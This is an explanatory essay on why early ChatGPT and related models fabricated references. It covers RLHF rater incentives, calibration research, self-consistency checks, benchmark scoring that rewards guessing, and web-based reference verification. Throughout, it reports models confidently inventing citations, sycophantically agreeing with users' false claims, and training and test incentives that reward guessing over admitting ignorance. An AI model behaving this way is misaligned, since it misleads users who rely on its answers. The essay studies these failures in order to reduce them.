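Suppose raters prefer "I don't know" to a reference only when they recognise the reference as invented. If every reference is invented and they spot 10% of them, the invented reference wins 90% of the comparisons and scores 2.2 points higher. It continues to score higher until they spot half of the fakes. How harmful the raters consider a fake reference makes no difference in this simple case, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. Schulman raised this limitation in his lecture. According to The Decoder, he also said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

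### What the raters rewarded

OpenAI probably made "I don't know" even less attractive to raters by telling them to put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. A list of five plausible papers looks much more helpful than an admission of ignorance, and a rater who does not check the papers has no evidence that the list is less truthful.

Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. One option was to train the model to refuse some requests, but the acceptable level of risk varies by application, and the model might also start refusing harmless requests.

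Even in the final evaluations, the instructions allowed contractors to rate a slightly less truthful answer higher if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. These instructions applied to InstructGPT. OpenAI did not publish the ones for ChatGPT, so the balance between truthfulness and helpfulness may have changed by then.

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to a bias in its training data, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It gave no figures, but such a preference would encourage fabrication, since a list of ten references looks more comprehensive than a list of three and gives the program more chances to invent one.

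OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and InstructGPT then learned to hedge even on easy questions. This is evidence against the idea that raters also preferred a confident tone and that ChatGPT learned to sound certain from them.

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this by asking what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. It listed uncertain factors, such as the cannonball's size and its distance from the pumpkin, then offered several outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. They suspected that raters had rewarded hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

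Yet in its answer about eating socks, the same model made up experts and expressed no doubt that they existed. These are only two answers, and the researchers picked the prompts to show the model's mistakes. But the answers are what one would expect if the model had learned to sound cautious without tying that caution to the information it had.

Human ratings did little to help the model match its expressions of uncertainty to what it knew. A rater can judge whether an answer sounds suitably modest, but cannot see whether the model had good grounds for that wording. The result resembles Kang and colleagues' third model, which learned to say "I don't know" from randomly chosen questions and then said it regardless of how familiar a question was.

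### The cost of caution

OpenAI could have trained the model to be more cautious, but it reported that this made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. Some of these refusals are hard to avoid unless the model can reliably identify which questions it would answer correctly.

Suppose, again for illustration, that users make 1,000 requests for a reference, and the model can answer 600 correctly. If it never declines, it invents the other 400. After training, it declines 90% of the requests it would have got wrong, but also 20% of those it would have got right. It now gives 480 real references and 40 invented ones. The share of its references that are invented has fallen from 40% to about 8%, but users have lost 120 correct answers.

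If raters spotted one fake in ten, they would have noticed only 36 of the 360 invented references that caution prevented. But many of the 120 unnecessary refusals would be obvious to them, because raters can often tell that a question has an answer. A developer relying on those ratings could conclude that the more cautious model was worse, although it gave far fewer false references.

ChatGPT showed signs of misplaced caution at its launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording, even though the information was available to it both times.

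Goldberg considered how a developer might teach a model to decline at the right times. SFT can easily teach it to avoid a category, such as all questions about people, but this is a poor substitute for declining when it lacks the answer. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Goldberg suggested starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know" and then using reinforcement learning. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

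Both warned that this would not be easy. Goldberg worried that the model would learn to say "I don't know" too often. Schulman pointed out that ChatGPT's long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements. There might be one error in 100 lines of code, for example, and a single score for the whole answer would not show where it is.

The penalty for drifting away from the SFT model could also have held InstructGPT back, but only slightly if raters had clearly favoured honest refusals. Gao observed that such a penalty applies to improvements in calibration just as it does to any other change, but InstructGPT's was weak. It equalled 0.02 times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer had become, so making "I don't know" 1,000 times as likely would have added a penalty of about 0.14 points. In the ranking example, a lead of 0.14 points corresponds to raters preferring an answer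 just 53% of the time.

### Training with checked facts

Reinforcement learning can reduce false answers when each answer is scored against a known correct one. Kang and colleagues tested this on trivia questions. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, took away 3 for a wrong one, and tried two different scores for "I don't know".

The two versions of the reward differed only in the score for "I don't know". In one, it scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess could never do worse than declining. The model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. In the other, "I don't know" scored zero. A correct answer earned 2 points, so a guess with probability p of being right was worth 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 60%. This change led the model to decline more often as questions became less familiar.

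Longer answers are harder to score, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to estimate how many facts in a biography or plot summary were true. These reward models can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and if they score false statements too highly, reinforcement learning encourages more of them. In a simpler test, they found that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers also depended on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. When those examples were all correct answers, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were true or false.

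They therefore built a "conservative" reward model, starting from the same pretrained Llama model that they wanted to improve:

1. They had a fine-tuned version of Llama write answers to a set of prompts.
2. An automatic version of Min and colleagues' claim-by-claim check counted the true and false facts, worth 2 and −3 points each.
3. They trained the reward model on these answers and scores.

Llama tended to get unfamiliar subjects wrong, so answers on subjects that were also unfamiliar to the reward model mostly had low scores in its training data, and it learned to predict low scores for them. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, and it vastly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects.

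Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false facts than either SFT alone or training with the standard reward model. It produced at least as many true facts as SFT alone, and about as many as training with the standard reward model. When the researchers asked about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, for example, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards replied only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

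The experiments used the same automatic check to produce the training scores and to evaluate the results, which weakens the comparison. A model could have learned to avoid the errors that the check detects while still making others. The experiments also covered biographies and plots, so they are indirect evidence about references.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used a different check in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained models to summarise using feedback on textual entailment, which is whether one text follows from another. A summary can be checked this way against its source article. Kang and colleagues list this work among several studies in which reinforcement learning improved factual accuracy. They also cite studies that achieved this with SFT, using refusals as the training answers to difficult questions.

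Goldberg proposed that, for questions without a source text, a person write a correct answer and a second model score the trained model's answer by comparing the two. The trained model would no longer have to imitate the person's words. Schulman suggested letting models retrieve and cite sources, and using other AI models to help raters, who were struggling to keep up.

A program could check references by searching for every title. In the illustrative calculation, this would raise d close to 100%, and a model with no knowledge of the subject would do better to decline. But a reward for real titles alone would favour the famous textbooks that models already remember well. To train a model to find the right article on a narrow question, the scorer would also have to judge whether each paper supports the claim it accompanies, which means reading the paper.

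## Confidence, calibration and admitting ignorance

A model can learn to decline questions it would get wrong only if it has some information about which ones those are. It is hard to tell from ChatGPT's replies whether it had this information, partly because people who called it "confident" could mean three different things.

People who discuss a model's confidence could mean the probability it assigns to an answer. Before it writes a date, for instance, it has a probability for every possible date, and the highest might be 90% or 2%. They could also mean how certain the wording is, since "the article appeared in 2016" sounds more certain than "it may have appeared in 2016". Or they could mean how much a reader trusts the answer.

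A model can state an answer confidently even when it assigns that answer a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply was a bare date with no sign of doubt, although a model that assigned nearly all its probability to one date would hardly ever give three different ones.

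Trust in an answer depends on the reader as well as the wording. An exact date, even a guessed one, looks more like knowledge than "sometime in autumn". In 2023, a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Kalai and Vempala write that the lawyers were fined $5,000 and had believed the cases were correct.

### What calibration measures

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer an 80% probability of being right. If eight are right, the probabilities match the results, and the model is calibrated on these questions. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If all ten are right, it is underconfident by 20.

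Ten answers are too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave ten answers at 80% confidence would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Researchers therefore collect hundreds or thousands of answers, group them by probability, and compare each group's average probability with the share that were right. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. If answers given at 80% are right 60% of the time, and an equal number given at 50% are right 50% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points.

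A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Walters and Wilder found that 45% of GPT-3.5's references were to real works. A model that gave every one of those references a 45% probability of being real would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader could not use its probabilities to pick out the real ones. The model would have to give real references higher probabilities than invented ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher probability than every wrong one.

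Calibration also doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods. Suppose it gives 20 possible papers a 5% probability each, and those probabilities are accurate. If it names one, it will be wrong 95% of the time, and its sentence may look the same as one about a paper it has learned well. The low probability helps the reader only if it changes what the model writes, for example by making it decline to name a paper.

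Knowing when to decline doesn't always take much knowledge. In the post announcing their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a small model that knows no Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Models judging their own answers

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic researchers reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) that language models could predict fairly well whether their own answers were correct. The researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly with no training beyond pretraining.

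"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. Good calibration depended on showing the model the options first. Otherwise, it would have to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

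Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less calibrated. Even the largest model was biased against choosing it, and 20 worked examples did not help. A request for a paper on an obscure topic may be difficult for a similar reason, because the model has to reject every candidate if none is real, rather than choose the best one.

Kadavath and colleagues next had the models answer questions in their own words. They put each answer in a new prompt and asked the model whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at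 a question also helped, particularly when the answers were short.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each question in a trivia test, they generated 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. When the training had covered only trivia, results on other tasks were less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage, and the predictions were mostly too low.

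Such a predictor might have learned only which questions are hard for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models that were about equally capable but had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictors had learned at least something specific to their own model.

These results make it more likely that ChatGPT's base model had some information about which of its statements were doubtful. But the best results depended on worked examples or extra training, which someone asking ChatGPT for five articles didn't provide. None of the tests involved generating references.

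### Calibration before and after human feedback

OpenAI later showed in its GPT-4 technical report that training after pretraining can weaken the link between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. OpenAI took part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and grouped the answer choices by the probability GPT-4 gave them. After pretraining, the probabilities generally matched the share of choices that were right. Calibration was significantly worse after the later training, which included RLHF.

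The model's calibration got worse, but its overall accuracy did not. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, the pretrained model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. The calibration test used different questions, but together the results suggest that RLHF changed the model's probabilities much more than how often it was right.

RLHF raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but worsened its calibration. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. The same training can therefore make a model less likely to repeat a popular myth while making its probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy, so a better TruthfulQA score is not evidence of better calibration.

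Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a brief test of an RLHF model, and they largely corrected it by changing one setting, the temperature, to 2.5. Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by this number, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. At 2.5, probabilities of 97% and 3% for two options become about 80% and 20%.

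Changing the temperature doesn't alter the order of the options, so it cannot add information about which one is right. Its success on three tests suggests that RLHF had mainly exaggerated the model's probabilities and left much of the underlying information intact. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this method could not repair.

Some loss of calibration could even be desirable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) wrote that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated by their theorem's measure, which compares the model's output with its training text. Such a model would decline to answer more often than is typical in that text. This does not explain GPT-4's result, because the multiple-choice questions had no option to decline.

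GPT-4's result is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT in 2022, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model. It also concerns probabilities for single letters, which ChatGPT's users never saw. They could judge its confidence only from its wording, and an invented reference usually came with no warning.

### Asking a model about its own references

Agrawal and colleagues tested references directly by asking each model to name five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, chosen at random from a standard list of 543. They then checked all 1,000 titles per model by web search.

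By this measure, Agrawal and colleagues found that 59.6% of ChatGPT's titles were fabricated, compared with 46.8% for GPT-4 and 73.6% for text-davinci-003. The rates for Meta's three Llama 2 chat models ranged from 66.2% to 76.7%.

ChatGPT was more accurate than text-davinci-003, its closest predecessor, in the biography test, but no one counted references there. On these topics, ChatGPT invented well over half of its references, a rate 14 percentage points lower than text-davinci-003's.

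The researchers then tried to identify the invented titles without looking anything up, by putting two kinds of question to the model that had produced them:

- A direct question asked whether the work existed. They tried three wordings, repeated each ten times and recorded the share of answers that were "yes". One wording told the model that a language model had generated the title, and another also showed it other references for comparison.
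- An indirect question asked who wrote the work. They asked it three times in separate conversations, then had the model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped, from 0% to 100%.

The indirect question borrows an idea from police interviews. A detective learns more by asking witnesses separately to describe what a suspect was holding than by asking each one whether it was a gun. A model can easily answer "yes" every time it is asked whether an invented paper exists, but it is less likely to give the same authors every time. One model confirmed the existence of a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", but when asked who wrote it, named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one conversation and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

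For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUC of 0.878 and the simplest direct question 0.887. The second figure means that the direct question would score a randomly chosen real title from GPT-4 above a randomly chosen invented one about 89% of the time. For ChatGPT, the indirect question worked better than any direct one. Combining both kinds gave the best results for every model, but the methods were not effective for text-davinci-003 or the two smaller Llama models.

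Suppose, for illustration, that a filter based on these questions keeps 80% of GPT-4's real titles and 20% of its invented ones. Out of 1,000 titles, it would keep about 426 real ones and 94 invented ones. The share of invented titles would fall from 47% to 18%, but the filter would also discard more than 100 real works.

A model can give consistent answers that are false. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and gave the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was so similar that GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer each time. The opposite error also occurred when a model named a real paper but could not recall its authors.

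Agrawal and colleagues concluded that hallucination was not entirely a training problem, because a model that invented a title often had information that could have shown it was fake. They therefore recommended looking for better ways to generate text, and described their questions as only partly reliable and too expensive for practical use. Later tests of other models have been less encouraging. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge references taken from published papers, the models did worse than chance, though an important difference is that they had not written the references themselves.

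### Lies, indifference or neither

After ChatGPT cited an invented AAAS study to him, Davis asked whether it had knowingly lied. He defined a lie as an intentionally false statement made to deceive, and contrasted it with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit in his 2005 book *On Bullshit*. In Davis's summary, a bullshitter doesn't know what is true and cares only about persuading or flattering the listener.

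Davis thought the invented study was bullshit at first, because the program only puts likely words together. In his view, it became a lie when ChatGPT admitted the fabrication and apologised. Agrawal and colleagues' results support this view better than the apology does, because they show that a model can contain evidence against a reference it has just presented as real. The researchers wrote that the model can be said to "know" when it is inventing references, but they put "know" in quotation marks.

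But having such evidence is not enough to make a false statement a lie, because a liar uses what they know to deceive somebody. In these experiments, the evidence appeared only when researchers asked further questions and compared the answers, and it was often wrong. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT used it to decide which references to invent, or that it aimed to deceive the user.

Indifference to truth better describes parts of the training. Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, and a rater who doesn't check a reference will reward a fake as readily as a real one. Narayanan and Kapoor used Frankfurt's term "bullshit" in the title of their December 2022 post for a similar reason.

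The description is less accurate for the training as a whole, because OpenAI's contractors marked down the falsehoods they noticed. Kadavath and colleagues' results also count against it, since a model completely indifferent to truth would not give higher probabilities to its right answers. A bullshitter in Davis's sense also aims to win over the listener, and showing that ChatGPT had this aim is as hard as showing that it wanted to deceive.

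Teresa Kubacka, the data scientist who had tested ChatGPT with an invented physical phenomenon, argued for a third view in a comment on Davis's post. She wrote that ChatGPT could not lie because it had no notion of truth, and that it had merely picked up the pattern that texts of this kind often refer to an AAAS article. Davis replied that in that case ChatGPT was not making "mistakes" and should not apologise.

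Her claim that ChatGPT had no notion of truth was probably too strong, because related models could estimate whether an answer was true. But her conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a system can track something and still get it wrong without lying, as a faulty thermometer does. On present evidence, the early fabrications were neither lies nor bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, because both require an aim that no one has demonstrated. It is still fair to call the training process indifferent, because it could reward an invented reference as much as a real one.

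The case for calling fabricated references lies would be much stronger if researchers showed that a model reliably identified them as false while writing them, and presented them as real because this had earned higher scores in training.

### Why an apology proves little

An apology would be evidence of knowledge if ChatGPT apologised for its false statements and defended its true ones. The early reports suggest no such pattern. ChatGPT apologised to Davis, gave Natan Slifkin a denial, and apologised to the economists who asked about price bubbles, then gave them two more invented papers.

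How much a user can learn from ChatGPT's apology for a reference depends mainly on how often the model also apologises when it was right. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of the references are invented and the user challenges every one. If ChatGPT apologises for 90% of the invented references and 80% of the real ones, an apology raises the chance that a reference is invented only from 55% to about 58%. If it apologised for only 10% of the real ones, the chance would rise to about 92%. A user who challenges only suspicious references will not learn how often the model apologises for correct ones.

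Some of ChatGPT's apologies were probably unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that the model could too readily accept obviously false statements from users. A commenter on Davis's post described something similar in ChatGPT. He asked whether a politician had made a particular claim, and ChatGPT answered no. When he insisted that she had, ChatGPT agreed. He took this as proof that the first answer was a lie, although the second answer only repeated what he had told it.

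Kadavath and colleagues also note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell whether they or someone else wrote a piece of text. When a user objects to a reference, the model receives the whole conversation as text and continues it. In human writing, an apology often follows an objection, so ChatGPT could produce one without rechecking the reference or having any record of how it generated that reference.

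An earlier error can also make a later one more likely. In later turns of the HalluHard test, GPT-5.2 repeated a fifth of the incorrect references from its first answer. A model may keep treating an invented paper as real only because the paper is already in the conversation, and it may apologize only because the user has objected.

Agrawal and colleagues' indirect questions avoid much of this. Each one starts a new conversation, doesn't hint that anything is wrong and asks for information the model has not yet given. Their direct questions also start new conversations, but the model can still answer "yes" if the title is plausible. A user testing a reference this way would learn more by asking for its authors in several new conversations than by accusing ChatGPT of making it up. Searching for the title is quicker and more reliable than either.

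### Scores that reward guessing

Even if a model has information about its own uncertainty, its developer may have little reason to train it to use that information. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so it never does worse on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

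Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests for their 2025 paper. Nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They proposed subtracting points for wrong answers, as some human exams do. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t and states the rule in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

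p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it is better to answer. At 70%, the value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it is better to decline. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equal. (The text of the 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which does not follow from its own formula. The 2026 version gives 3.)

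The table shows the average score per reference under the rule for Walters and Wilder's audit, in which 45% of GPT-3.5's references and 82% of GPT-4's were real. Any real work counts as right.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −4.50 | −0.80 | 0 |

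With no penalty, both models score higher than one that never gives a reference. With a penalty of one point, GPT-3.5 would have done slightly better by declining every request. GPT-4 would also have done better by declining every request at a 90% threshold. Either model could have scored higher by giving only its most reliable references, but that requires the kind of sorting that Agrawal and colleagues attempted.

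Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues wanted to add them to the established tests, arguing that a few special tests for hallucination have little influence when the main rankings still reward guessing. They also wanted to tell the model the threshold in every question, because no single threshold suits all uses. In the later paper, they noted that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

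An examiner can also use stated confidence thresholds to test whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, which the 2025 paper calls "behavioral calibration". The examiner asks the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises, and whether the answers it does give are accurate enough for each threshold. The model doesn't have to attach a percentage to every sentence, which would often sound unnatural.

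### Does the scoring rule change which model wins?

Kalai and colleagues tried out the argument on SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each model a simple way to catch its own errors:

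1. The model answered the question twice, independently.
2. The researchers showed it both answers and had it judge whether they agreed.
3. If they agreed, the first answer counted. If not, the model declined to answer.

This method resembles Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of author lists. On the ordinary test, it reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

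Kalai and colleagues also found the models strongly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the error-catching method, although each question included the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a useful safeguard looks like an improvement. It doesn't show how far test scores have shaped the models that companies release. The researchers called the experiment stylised, and did not adjust the models' settings or account for the cost of the extra answers. Three of the four had worked at OpenAI, which publishes both models and tests, so they have direct experience of the incentives but also an interest in the explanation.

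The argument also explains why hallucinations persist better than it explains why ChatGPT invented references in 2022. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT mainly by contractors' preferences, and its measure of hallucination did not penalise a model for declining to answer. But OpenAI also used TruthfulQA, whose "true and informative" score gives an evasive answer no more credit than a false one, so a model can raise its score by guessing.

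### Counting refusals separately

SimpleQA can separately measure the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. The table compares a small version of GPT-5 with the older o4-mini, using results from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, as Kalai and colleagues reported them. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
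|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 point | −0.04 | −0.51 |

o4-mini answered two percentage points more of the questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it attempted almost all of them and got three quarters wrong, nearly three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini. When gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

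The newer model's lower accuracy apparently came from declining to answer questions, because it overtook o4-mini when the 2026 paper's tests stated the scoring rule. But it was not cautious enough to be reliable. It attempted 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong, so even with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

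These figures are for small models. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that some other models came close to 100% on SimpleQA. A model that gets every question right has no need to decline, so the test can't show how it handles ignorance. OpenAI also argued that accuracy in real use can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

### Would such a test have exposed ChatGPT's references?

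SimpleQA did not exist in 2022, but OpenAI could have written a similar test. Such a test would probably have shown that ChatGPT often gave false answers from memory. In Min and colleagues' study, nearly a third of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT declined only 14% of the requests. Reporting wrong and declined answers separately would also have distinguished a model that made up answers from one that could answer few questions and declined the rest.

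The results would have been a useful warning beside the closed-domain rate of 21%, but they would not have shown how often ChatGPT invented references. A SimpleQA question has one short answer that the examiner already knows, whereas a request for five papers has many acceptable answers, and the examiner has to look up whatever the model returns. A model could do well on questions about politicians and films and still invent most of the articles it cites on kidney disease.

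OpenAI's published measures in 2022 did not include a check for invented references, although such a check would have been easy and cheap and would have found the problem almost at once. If ChatGPT invented 55% of its references, and the references were independent, a list of five had about a 2% chance of containing no fakes. Agrawal and colleagues paid $75 for 3,000 web searches, enough to check 1,000 titles from each of three models.

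Models can now run a similar check before a reader sees the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and research tools that could search the web. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. The study counted these addresses as invented, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

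They then gave three models a program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A working address can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. The tool was much less effective with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which ran the check but kept giving addresses that had already failed.
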